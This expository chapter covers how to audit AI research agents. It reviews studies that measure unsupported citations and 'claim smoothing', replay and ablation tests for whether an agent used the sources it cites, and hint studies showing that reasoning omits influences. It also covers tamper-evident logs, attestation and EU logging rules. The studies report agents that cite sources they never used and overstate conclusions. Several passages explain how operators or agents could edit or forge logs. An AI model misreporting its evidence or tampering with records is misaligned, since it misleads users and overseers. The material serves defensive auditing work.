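Newer measurements show that how often evidence supports a claim depends heavily on what counts as support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which gives agents unsolved biomedical questions, checked 4,649 citations to papers that exist. The papers fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. The success rate is therefore 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts. A second judge put the unsupported share at 10.6%. In *Verifiable by Construction*, models had to support clinical claims with exact quotations, and the quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of claims, depending on the model. Quotations that gave no support were rare.

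Searching makes citations more reliable, but only up to a point. *MagTrace* (2026) tested claims about the magnetic order of materials. Among citations with an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time when a model cited papers from memory, 5% with a single search, and 7% with a full agent. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that factual accuracy fell as they searched more, even though the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Checking whether a few links open would therefore not reveal the errors.

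Revision can also damage the citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's deep research agent lost an average of seven supported claims and eleven citations when it revised a report. An auditor should therefore check the final version, even if an earlier draft passed.

A report can mislead even when each citation is correct. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's early findings influence what it searches for next and when it stops, so the documents it reads may be an unrepresentative sample. To detect this, an auditor needs to know which documents the agent could have opened but didn't.

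The agent may also draw a stronger conclusion than its documents support. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. To measure it, one model searches the cited documents for evidence supporting each main conclusion in a report, and another searches them for exceptions and counter-evidence. A judge then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. For example, one report concluded that a newer way of generating images looked more promising than an older one. A paper it cited found that people preferred the newer model's pictures, but a table in the same paper gave that model a lower score on another test.

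On ResearcherBench, the largest of the four question sets, 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol and 29% from GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 or higher, meaning they were materially too strong. The share was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Checking single facts would miss much of this overstatement, because each conclusion can have real support in the documents.

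Singha Roy and colleagues also found that Luna, one of the two best systems in this comparison, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably had only the few lines the search tool returned.

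## Testing whether the agent used the evidence it cites

To distinguish run A from run B, where the model produced "14%" from memory, an investigator has to change the trial report and see whether the answer changes. Checking the citation against the report can't distinguish the two runs.

The investigator needs an experiment only for text that the log shows entered the prompt, because the model can't have read a document whose text never did. This can rule out even documents the agent retrieved. According to *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), Roh and Han found in tool-call logs that search agents often answer without reading the passages they retrieved.

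### The basic test

1. Pick one claim and one item, and decide what will count as a change in the answer.
2. Restore the run to the point where the model received the item, with the same model, settings and earlier messages.
3. Rerun it several times from there without changing anything.
4. Remove or alter the item, keep everything else the same, and rerun it equally often.
5. Compare the two sets of answers.

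Researchers call the removal of an item ablation. Suppose the hospital alters the report's figure from 14% to 11% and does ten reruns of each version. These are invented results for an agent that works as in run A and one that works as in run B:

| Agent | "14%" with the original report | "14%" with the altered report | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 70 points |
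| Answers from memory | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 points |

If the alteration had no effect, a drop of 70 points or more would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. A drop of at least 10 points would occur about half the time, so the second result is no evidence of influence, though it doesn't rule out a modest one. A drop from 9 to 6 would occur by chance 15% of the time, and the hospital would need 30 to 40 reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

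Even unchanged reruns can end differently. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) call the unchanged rerun a placebo. They took 143 recorded runs from a simulated online shop and restarted each one five times just before its first irreversible action. They discarded 40 runs because fewer than four of the five reruns ended the same way as the original.

### Removing an item or altering it

Removing the report is simpler than altering the figure in it. But if the agent in run A also remembers the trial, it will still answer "14%" without the report, and the test won't show that it had read the table. Altering the figure avoids this problem because memory and the report then lead to different answers.

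*From Evidence to Action* (2026) used both methods on three agents that had to consult records before taking an action. When the researchers withheld one decisive record in 43 cases, the agents became 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted about half the time. In 22 of the cases, the researchers also changed the record so that it ruled the action out, which lowered the probability of acting by 55 to 70 points. In 65 of 66 episodes in which the agents acted without the record, they had called the tool that should have supplied it.

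An investigator who alters a figure has to change it everywhere it appears, including the abstract and the search results, or the prompt will contain conflicting figures. The new figure also has to be believable, since a model may ignore an impossible one, such as a reduction of 900%.

An agent might also recall "14%", check the report, and switch to the "11%" it finds there. The test would count this as influence, even though the figure in the original run came from memory. That is probably the right result for the doctor, because such an agent would notice if the journal corrected its table.

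### Redundant sources

Suppose the agent opened both the trial report and a registry page with the same result. It answers "14%" nine times out of ten when it has either source or both, but only two times out of ten when it has neither. Removing just one source doesn't change how often the agent gives that answer, so each source appears to have no influence, even though removing both lowers the rate by 70 percentage points.

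Removing one agent at a time can also understate how much each contributes to a group. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a reference method gives two roles contributions of 3 and 11, but removing one role at a time gives them only 0 and 8.

One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages what an item adds over every possible order of adding the items. It would credit the report and the registry page with 35 points each. But ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations, and each combination needs several reruns. A method that needs fewer reruns is to remove every document that contains the figure, check that the answer changes, and then put the documents back one at a time.

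Even removing documents one at a time takes many reruns for a long report. If the hospital's agent opened 60 documents for its ten-page review, rerunning it ten times without each document and ten times with all 60 would take 610 reruns. The hospital would do better to test only the claims that affect treatment.

### Influence through the next search

A document can also matter because of what the agent searches for after reading it. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent used her name in its next query and found the party. The first passage doesn't support the answer, but without it the agent would not have known whose party to look up.

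To find out how common this is, they ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. They then checked whether the final answer got worse, whether the next query found less of the right evidence, and whether the agent needed more turns. They also gave each document alone to a model with the question, to see whether it helped.

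Over 23,322 observations, the two measures of usefulness had almost no correlation (−0.026). In 35.7% of cases, a document helped the agent but was no help on its own. That share may be too high, because deleting any document shortens the prompt and moves the others up, which can change the agent's next query regardless of what the document contained. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made the model's output as deterministic as they could, but that doesn't remove this effect. Replacing the document with an irrelevant one of the same length would be a better comparison.

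In this example, the replay has to begin before the second search. If an investigator removes the Lingle passage only from the prompt for the final answer, the party still appears in the later passage and the answer does not change.

### Live tools

An agent that repeats its searches on the live web may find different pages than it did the first time. It may also send an email or charge a card again. The investigator therefore needs a copy of the environment in which these actions have no outside effect. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses snapshots to restore the tools' state, so both versions of a run start under the same conditions. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action up to the chosen step and check that each result matches the original byte for byte before they intervene.

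After the change, however, the agent may quickly ask for pages that nobody recorded. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action a web agent had chosen at its first step and let the agent continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the two runs were already on quite different pages. The investigator can still compare how such runs end, but comparing them step by step reveals little.

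If only the altered reruns need the live web, and the web has changed, they may all be wrong in the same direction. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a study of replay for training coding agents, warns that averaging more samples cannot generally remove such a systematic shift. Running both versions against the same live tools on the same day helps, but it tests how the agent would behave today rather than how it behaved in the original run.

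### Two studies of citation faithfulness

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested citations by adding words to a document instead of removing a source. They used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from supplied documents, and questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The model first answered from five passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from its answer, typically two to four word fragments long, onto the end of a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. If it now cited the altered document for the phrase, they took this as a sign of post-rationalization, as in run B.

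The model cited the doctored document in 57% of cases when it had earlier judged that document relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when it had earlier cited that document for something else. The rate was 12% for random documents.

The first figure is the success rate of a trap, counted only where the phrase reappeared in the new answer. The paper's abstract presents it as "up to 57% of the citations" lacking faithfulness, which is easy to misread as the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The set-up may also have encouraged the behaviour, because Command R+ first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them.

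The test also doesn't distinguish run A from run B. A model could take a fact from the right passage and then choose its citation by looking for matching words. Its citations would be unreliable, but the fact would not have come from memory.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

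The control is a run without the planted words, which shows how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. In the main version of the test, deleting the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt in this set-up. The researchers had chosen a passage that this answer did not cite, so the control rate is zero by construction. For random passages, they had to measure the control rate, and the model cited the passage without any planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

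The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the doctored passage counts, the rate is 79% to 90%, but it is 100% without the planted words because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

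These results are for the main version. Other researchers trained the search agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
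| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the first column as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That rate fits two of the three sets, but across all three, the model followed the planted words in 145 of 1,123 cases, or about one in eight.

Reinforcement learning did not detectably lower the rate for any of the three agents, which makes sense because the rewards did not depend on the citations. The only clear difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 points worse than the original model. But the study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a training method that cut the rate by a third.

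The study was also small. It used free computing time and tested one 7-billion-parameter model and three agents trained from it. The agents normally do their own searching, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model.

The researchers also mention an innocent explanation for some of the flagged citations. The instructions were to answer from the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the" once they had been planted there. The researchers did not check by hand how many cases this might explain.

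### Measuring influence next to citation

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, combine a citation check with ablation. Their system removes each retrieved document in turn, generates the answer again, and scores the change:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

Each change runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The system then sorts the documents into four groups:

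| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

The trial report in run B would be called a "hallucinated citation", which is an odd name because the report is real and supports the claim. The "uncited but influential" group is also useful to an auditor, because it would include a press page that shaped the answer but was not cited.

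Faizan and Alharthi switched the ablation off for their main evaluation of 7,405 HotpotQA questions because, with ten documents, it requires eleven model calls per question. The influence results come from a single worked example. A 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited only the two correct articles. The system classified one of these as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. It also classified seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

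The scores don't really support the apparent gap between citation and influence. The average influence of the ten documents was 0.97 out of 1. Eight of them were above the threshold, so even if all eight scored 1, the remaining two must have scored at least 0.65 each. Removing the "hallucinated" source therefore changed most of the output too. It fell below the threshold only because the system normally uses the median score for that question as the threshold. If the answer changes almost completely whichever document is removed, the model may be sensitive to any change in its prompt. A placebo, such as replacing a document with an unrelated one, could have tested this.

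A low score would not have proved that a document had no influence. If removing a document lowers the probability of the top answer from 90% to 60%, a model that always picks the most likely answer still gives the same one, and the change in words is zero. Ideally, the test would compare the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer with and without the document, but the software did not provide them.

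### Finding the step that caused a failure

The same method works on steps as well as documents. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find where groups of agents go wrong. It defines the decisive error as the earliest action that, if corrected, turns a failure into a success.

For a failed run, a language model that has seen the right answer goes through the steps in order and proposes a small correction to each. After each correction, the system replays the rest of the run. The first correction that leads to success marks the decisive error. The researchers also take successful runs, corrupt one step, and replay the rest. If the run then fails, they know the corrupted step was responsible. They collected more than 2,000 examples through these two methods and trained a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find the decisive step from the log alone.

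In one example, agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. They gave the wrong region because one agent had fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, though a coding error at step 6 looked like an obvious cause.

Finding the right step from a log was very hard. Without access to the correct answer, AgenTracer-8B succeeded in 21% of cases on one part of an existing test and 37% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from 2025, scored 19% and 39%. Zhang and colleagues present their model as consistently better than such systems, but here it did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on only the first part.

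Their labels may also contain errors, because the procedure replays each correction only once and has no placebo. Canale and Soulis cite a dataset in which 6.9% of failed runs succeeded when researchers reran them without corrections. If every replay had that chance of succeeding by luck, an investigator who tried ten useless corrections would have about a 51% chance of finding at least one "decisive error".

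Canale and Soulis built their own test to avoid this. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action, and they replay both the replacement and the original action five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates. Across 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps, the best of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points. A successful repair shows that the run could still have been saved at that step, which may come well after the original mistake.

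### Whether the agent's reasoning can replace the test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If everything that influenced the answer reliably appeared in this text, an investigator could read it instead of rerunning the agent.

Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily faithful.

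Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint and averaged 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

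A keyword count suggests that models acknowledge the hint much less often in the text users see. They acknowledged it in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 points apart.

More encouragingly, Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Models may also acknowledge some influences more often than others. Young cites a study of logical puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A press page with the correct figure would be a helpful hint.

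All these rates measure how often a model leaves out something that influenced it. In Run B, the agent does the opposite and names a source that did not influence it. A model could acknowledge every hint and still claim to have read tables it had ignored, so the hospital could not use even a rate of 90% to judge how far to trust a sentence like "according to the table". The researchers could also calculate the rates only because they had run each question with and without the hint, which is the same kind of test that reading the model's reasoning was supposed to replace.

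A model's written reasoning is probably more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies that support this. A model working through a long calculation may depend on the intermediate results it has written down, whereas it can recall "14%" without writing any steps. But even in mathematics the text can be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote down a mistake and later corrected it without mentioning the correction.

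Researchers disagree somewhat about how to treat an agent's stated reasoning. Rasheed and colleagues want research agents to store it in the provenance graph, so that reviewers can inspect why the agent reached a conclusion and test what would have changed it. Wang and colleagues class any link taken from stated reasoning as declared, like a citation, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. They accept such links if the record labels them as declared and someone checks them by replay or annotation.

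Wang and colleagues have the better argument about what the text proves. Rasheed and colleagues themselves write that the chain of inference exists only as activity inside the model, which vanishes once the model has produced the text. Storing the written reasoning can't recover that activity, but it is still worth doing, partly because the reasoning often becomes input to later steps, and an investigator needs the exact input to restart the run. The reasoning can also help an investigator decide what to test. If the reasoning in run B contains the words "I remember this trial", the hospital has a good reason to alter the report and run the agent again. If it contains "the table gives 14%", the hospital still has to do the same test to find out whether the agent used the table.

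## Protecting the record so that outsiders can rely on it

A replay starts from the saved log, and the hospital that runs the agent usually keeps that log. This causes no trouble when the hospital is investigating its own agent. But if a regulator asks whether the agent took "14%" from a press page, the hospital has a motive to remove the page from the log before answering, and the regulator can't tell from an ordinary text file whether somebody has edited it.

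### Three levels of assurance

Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance, their term for how well a trace is protected. At the lowest level, the harness writes a log that its operator can edit, shorten or reorder. At the second, the trace is tamper-evident, so other people can detect such changes. At the third, the trace is attested, which means it also carries a verifiable statement of which system produced it.

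They found neither of the two higher levels in the published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they reviewed. Some systems may have protections that the descriptions leave out, but an outsider can't count on that. Wang and colleagues consider a plain log good enough for debugging, where the same people write and read it, but not for an audit.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues use a finer scale that runs from no protection, through append-only storage (where nobody can delete or reorder entries) and hash chains, to digital signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. One of these, by Ojewale and colleagues, records events in a model's life, such as the start of fine-tuning, rather than an agent's tool calls.

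The agent may also be able to damage the log. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not check for altered logs, but an agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to overwrite any file on its machine. The recorder should therefore store its log where the agent has no write permission.

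### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. If one character of the text changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each record's hash covers both the record and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(record i, hᵢ₋₁)

Run C left six records, and the press summary appears in three of them: the search result (record 3), the opened page (record 4) and the final prompt (record 5). Suppose somebody at the hospital deletes it from record 3. This changes h₃, which is part of the input for h₄, so h₄ changes too, and then h₅ and h₆. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the stored hashes no longer match from record 3 onwards.

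But the hospital can recalculate the chain too. It can replace the press summary with the trial report in all three records and compute new values for h₃ to h₆ in a fraction of a second, and every link in the new chain will fit. Only somebody who already has the old h₆ can tell that the log has changed, so the hospital has to give its latest hash to an outside party, called a witness, at regular intervals.

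*halo-record*, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, works this way. It puts each record into a standard format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and hashes it together with the previous hash. The first record uses 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. The witness receives only the number of records and the latest hash. The documentation warns that an operator without an outside witness "can delete the bad day and re-seal the chain".

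A witness can't detect every change or omission in the record. If the hospital lodges its hash at midnight, it can rewrite this morning's run until then. It can also leave out a step when it first writes the log, or run the agent five times and record only the run it likes best. To make this selective recording harder, the witness could require the hospital to submit the doctor's question and a run number before each run starts. The hospital would then have to explain any run with no recorded ending.

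Few companies seem to be using the package yet. In *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), Kuan said the adopters were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He also mentioned the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, when an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days and investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. That case shows why logs matter, but a hash chain can't recover a missing log, and attackers are unlikely to install a recorder on their own agents.

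### Merkle trees and public logs

To check one record in a chain against the latest hash, an auditor has to recalculate every link after it. If the hospital has a million records, it could have to hand over the data of thousands of patients just to verify one record.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. The witness stores the root. In a tree of eight records, the hospital can prove that record 3 is present by supplying the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root.

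Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the hospital can use about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that one record is among a million without revealing the others.

The proof shows that a record is present but doesn't rule out others. In run C, the hospital could prove that the agent searched for the trial without disclosing the next record, in which the agent opened the press page. The auditor therefore has to ask for every record in the run, and can tell whether the set is complete only if the records are numbered consecutively and the last one includes the total.

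Web browsers already depend on trees like this. Under Certificate Transparency, the bodies that issue security certificates for websites publish them in public logs, and each log can prove that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes a similar log for agents. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that the operator sign a statement about each important action and submit it to an independent log. The log would return a receipt that the operator could later show as proof that the statement was recorded. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) suggests a standard format for the records themselves.

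All three are Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and these have no official standing. These versions expired between late September and late November 2026.

### Signatures

A signer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest on their scale because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. That ranking is too high if the operator, here the hospital, holds the secret key, because it can rewrite its log and sign the new version. The signature does prevent others from forging a log in the hospital's name, and it prevents the hospital from disowning a log it has already handed over.

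A signature from a tool's provider is more useful to an auditor. If a trial registry signs every page it returns, together with the request and the time, the hospital can't invent a page and attribute it to the registry. The signature doesn't show that the page is correct or that the model used it. It also doesn't stop the hospital from discarding a signed page that it doesn't want the auditor to see.

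To find discarded pages, an auditor needs records from the sites that served them. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes that the user, the agent and each outside service all record their own behaviour, and that each request carry an identifier connecting the records. If the press site took part, its records would show the visit even if the hospital's log didn't.

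They give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's. With linked records, the user could find out which of the three agents made the mistake and whom to ask for a refund.

The scheme works only if every party agrees to keep such records, and a press site has little reason to do so. The shared identifier could also let two websites discover that their requests came from the same doctor's question. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow each operator to store its own agent's records and send copies to the other side, but they acknowledge this requires more trust than an independent store.

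### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor compares this hash with the hash of the published harness. If they match, the hospital has not swapped in a version that leaves press pages out of the log. The protected program can also hold the key that signs the log, so the hospital can't sign an edited copy.

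The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody has to examine the harness's code, because the chip will also sign the hash of a faulty program. If the hospital rents its model over the internet, the attestation covers the harness but not the model, unless the provider attests its own machines. If an employee reads the press page on a phone and types "14%" into the question, the harness will record the question accurately but not show where the figure came from.

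In the commentary *Technology Innovation Institute*, Aaraj (2026) argues that attestation, cryptographic records and strong identity checks can together prove that an agent "accessed only authorized data and tools". This is true only if the attested software enforces the right rule. For the hospital's rule, somebody has to decide which web pages count as press material, and the chip can't check that decision.

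### What sealing a log costs, and what it leaves unchecked

Aegis, which links its records in a hash chain and signs them, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. This is the only measured overhead for a sealed log. It covers the whole path, including the policy check and a network round trip, so hashing and signing probably account for only a small part of it. Nian and colleagues don't report that part separately, and *halo-record*'s documentation gives no timings.

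A record protected against tampering can still be wrong. In the airline records that Liu examined, the software had listed the grader's steps among the agent's actions. A hash chain would have preserved this mistake. Wang and colleagues make the same point about judgments added to a trace. If a model wrongly decides that the trial report supports a claim, attestation can't correct the decision.

The saved states that investigators use for replays also need protection. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can target an agent's state when software saves and restores it. If somebody has altered the state saved before the agent answered "14%", a replay will test a different run from the one that produced that answer.

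### When only the text survives

Sometimes nobody has the log, perhaps because a colleague pasted the agents' text into an email and the system has since deleted its records. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such cases, Implicit Execution Tracing, which biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key.

Before a language model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The tracing software uses the agent's key and the last few tokens to shuffle the vocabulary. It then nudges the scores in a pattern that also depends on the key, reverses the shuffle, and lets the model choose a token as usual. A single token gives almost no evidence of which agent wrote it, but over a long passage the tokens fit that agent's pattern better than any other agent's.

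An auditor who holds all the keys can measure this. If xⱼ(a) is how well token j fits agent a's pattern, the score for agent a at position t is the average over the next w tokens:

f(t, a) = [xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)] / w

The agent with the highest score is the likely author. The auditor marks a boundary between two agents' passages where that agent's lead over the others changes and does not revert.

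The method was 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate in assigning tokens to agents than the best existing watermarks adapted to the same task. It had a clearer advantage in recovering the order of the agents' passages in the final text. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.91 to 0.95, against 0.78 to 0.83 for the best alternative. The order of passages may differ from the order in which the agents exchanged messages.

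In the harder test, the researchers removed the agents' names from the transcripts, used the method to restore them, and then tried to find the agent responsible for a failure. The three search procedures picked the right agent in 22% to 24% of cases, compared with 33% to 54% when the transcripts had their original names. Comparing the restored transcripts with ones that had no names favors the method, because a procedure can hardly name the right agent when the transcript contains no names. A random pick from a group of four would be right 25% of the time, so whether the restored names helped more than guessing depends on how many agents the transcripts contained.

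The signal did not detectably harm the model's answers on two sets of mathematics problems. But the operator has to control how the model picks its tokens, which companies that rent a model usually can't do. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal. The researchers did not test deliberate removal or forgery. Forgery seems a real concern because the auditor checks the text with the same keys the agents use to write it, so anyone who obtained those keys could probably imitate any of the agents.

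The answer "14%" is far too short to carry such a signal. A ten-page review by several agents would be long enough.

### What European law requires

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the systems once they are in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

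Two other articles cover storage. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, the company that provides the system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system has a similar duty for logs under its own control. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the same six-month minimum for these users. If the hospital rents its agent from a company that holds all the logs, the hospital may have no logs to keep.

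None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, a date many guides still give, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The National Law Review reports that this amendment entered into force on 27 July.

| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
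| AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a design change |

An agent that only finds and summarizes clinical trials may well fall outside both annexes, so these articles would not require the hospital to keep a log. If the agent recommended treatments for particular patients, it could count as a medical device.

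Article 12 doesn't require hashes, signatures or an outside witness, so an editable log could satisfy it. A log that omits the text of the pages the agent read could also satisfy it, if that level of detail suited the system's purpose. The law therefore requires much less than an auditor would need to investigate run C.

Six months is also short compared with the five years the amendment gives the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, to impose fines on the companies it supervises. A company could lawfully delete its logs long before that period ends. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but the order helps only if it arrives before the company has deleted the logs.

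### Personal data and trade secrets

A log with enough detail for an audit may contain patients' names, passwords, confidential documents and whatever the agent has stored in its memory. Under EU data protection law, organisations may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and in some cases must erase it on request. If a hospital erases a patient's question from a hash chain, the chain no longer passes verification.

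The usual solution is to keep the text outside the chain and put only its hash inside. The hospital can then delete the text without breaking the chain. An auditor can see that a record existed and that its text is gone. Wang and colleagues point out that this deletion can remove the material a verifier would want to check.

Hashing also protects short entries poorly. There are only about 40,000 possible birth dates for people now alive, and a computer can hash them all in less than a second to find the match. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, then deleting that number together with the text.

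*halo-record* stores a hash and a summary of tool arguments, never the raw arguments. It removes from the summary anything that looks like a common type of secret or personal data, which, according to Zorz, it finds by matching patterns. This should work for card numbers but could easily miss "the mayor's daughter, who has the rare blood disease". The hospital also has to store the original texts somewhere else if it wants an auditor to check its claims, because the auditor can't check a figure like "14%" against a hash.

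Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator could seal only the structure of a trace: its items, their links and their order. An outsider could then detect a deleted or reordered step without seeing any tool arguments or memory contents. That might show that run C had a step between the search and the answer, but not that the agent opened a press page during that step.

Trade secrets cause a similar problem, because the company that supplies the hospital's agent may not want the hospital to store its system prompt. The company could give the hospital a hash of the prompt instead. If a dispute arises years later, the company can show the prompt to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor can use the hash to check that it is the one the agent used. This works only if the company has kept the prompt, since nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

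## How a third party audits a trace

Suppose a regulator has the hospital's logs of 10,000 runs, and their hashes match the ones an outside witness has held since the runs. The regulator knows that nobody has edited the logs since then. It still has to find out how often the agent took clinical figures from press material, and its staff can't read every run.

Two guides from 2026 describe how to approach this. Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps, and Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles. Several people worked on both, so the guides agree on most points. Combined, they give this order:

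1. Fix the question.
2. Check that the record is complete enough to answer it.
3. Read some runs by hand.
4. Write a rubric, which is a set of rules for labelling a run.
5. Have a model apply the rubric, and compare its labels with people's labels on runs that nobody used to write it.
6. Relate the labels to the outcomes of the runs.

### From a question to a rubric

"Did the agent cheat?" is too vague to answer from a log. The regulator might want to know whether the agent ever used a press page, how often it did, or whether doing so made its answers more accurate. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the burden of proof depends on which question is asked. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that something happens, so the search should miss as little as possible, and people can discard the false alarms. To estimate a rate or an effect, the regulator also has to know how often the search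 misses real cases and how often it flags false ones.

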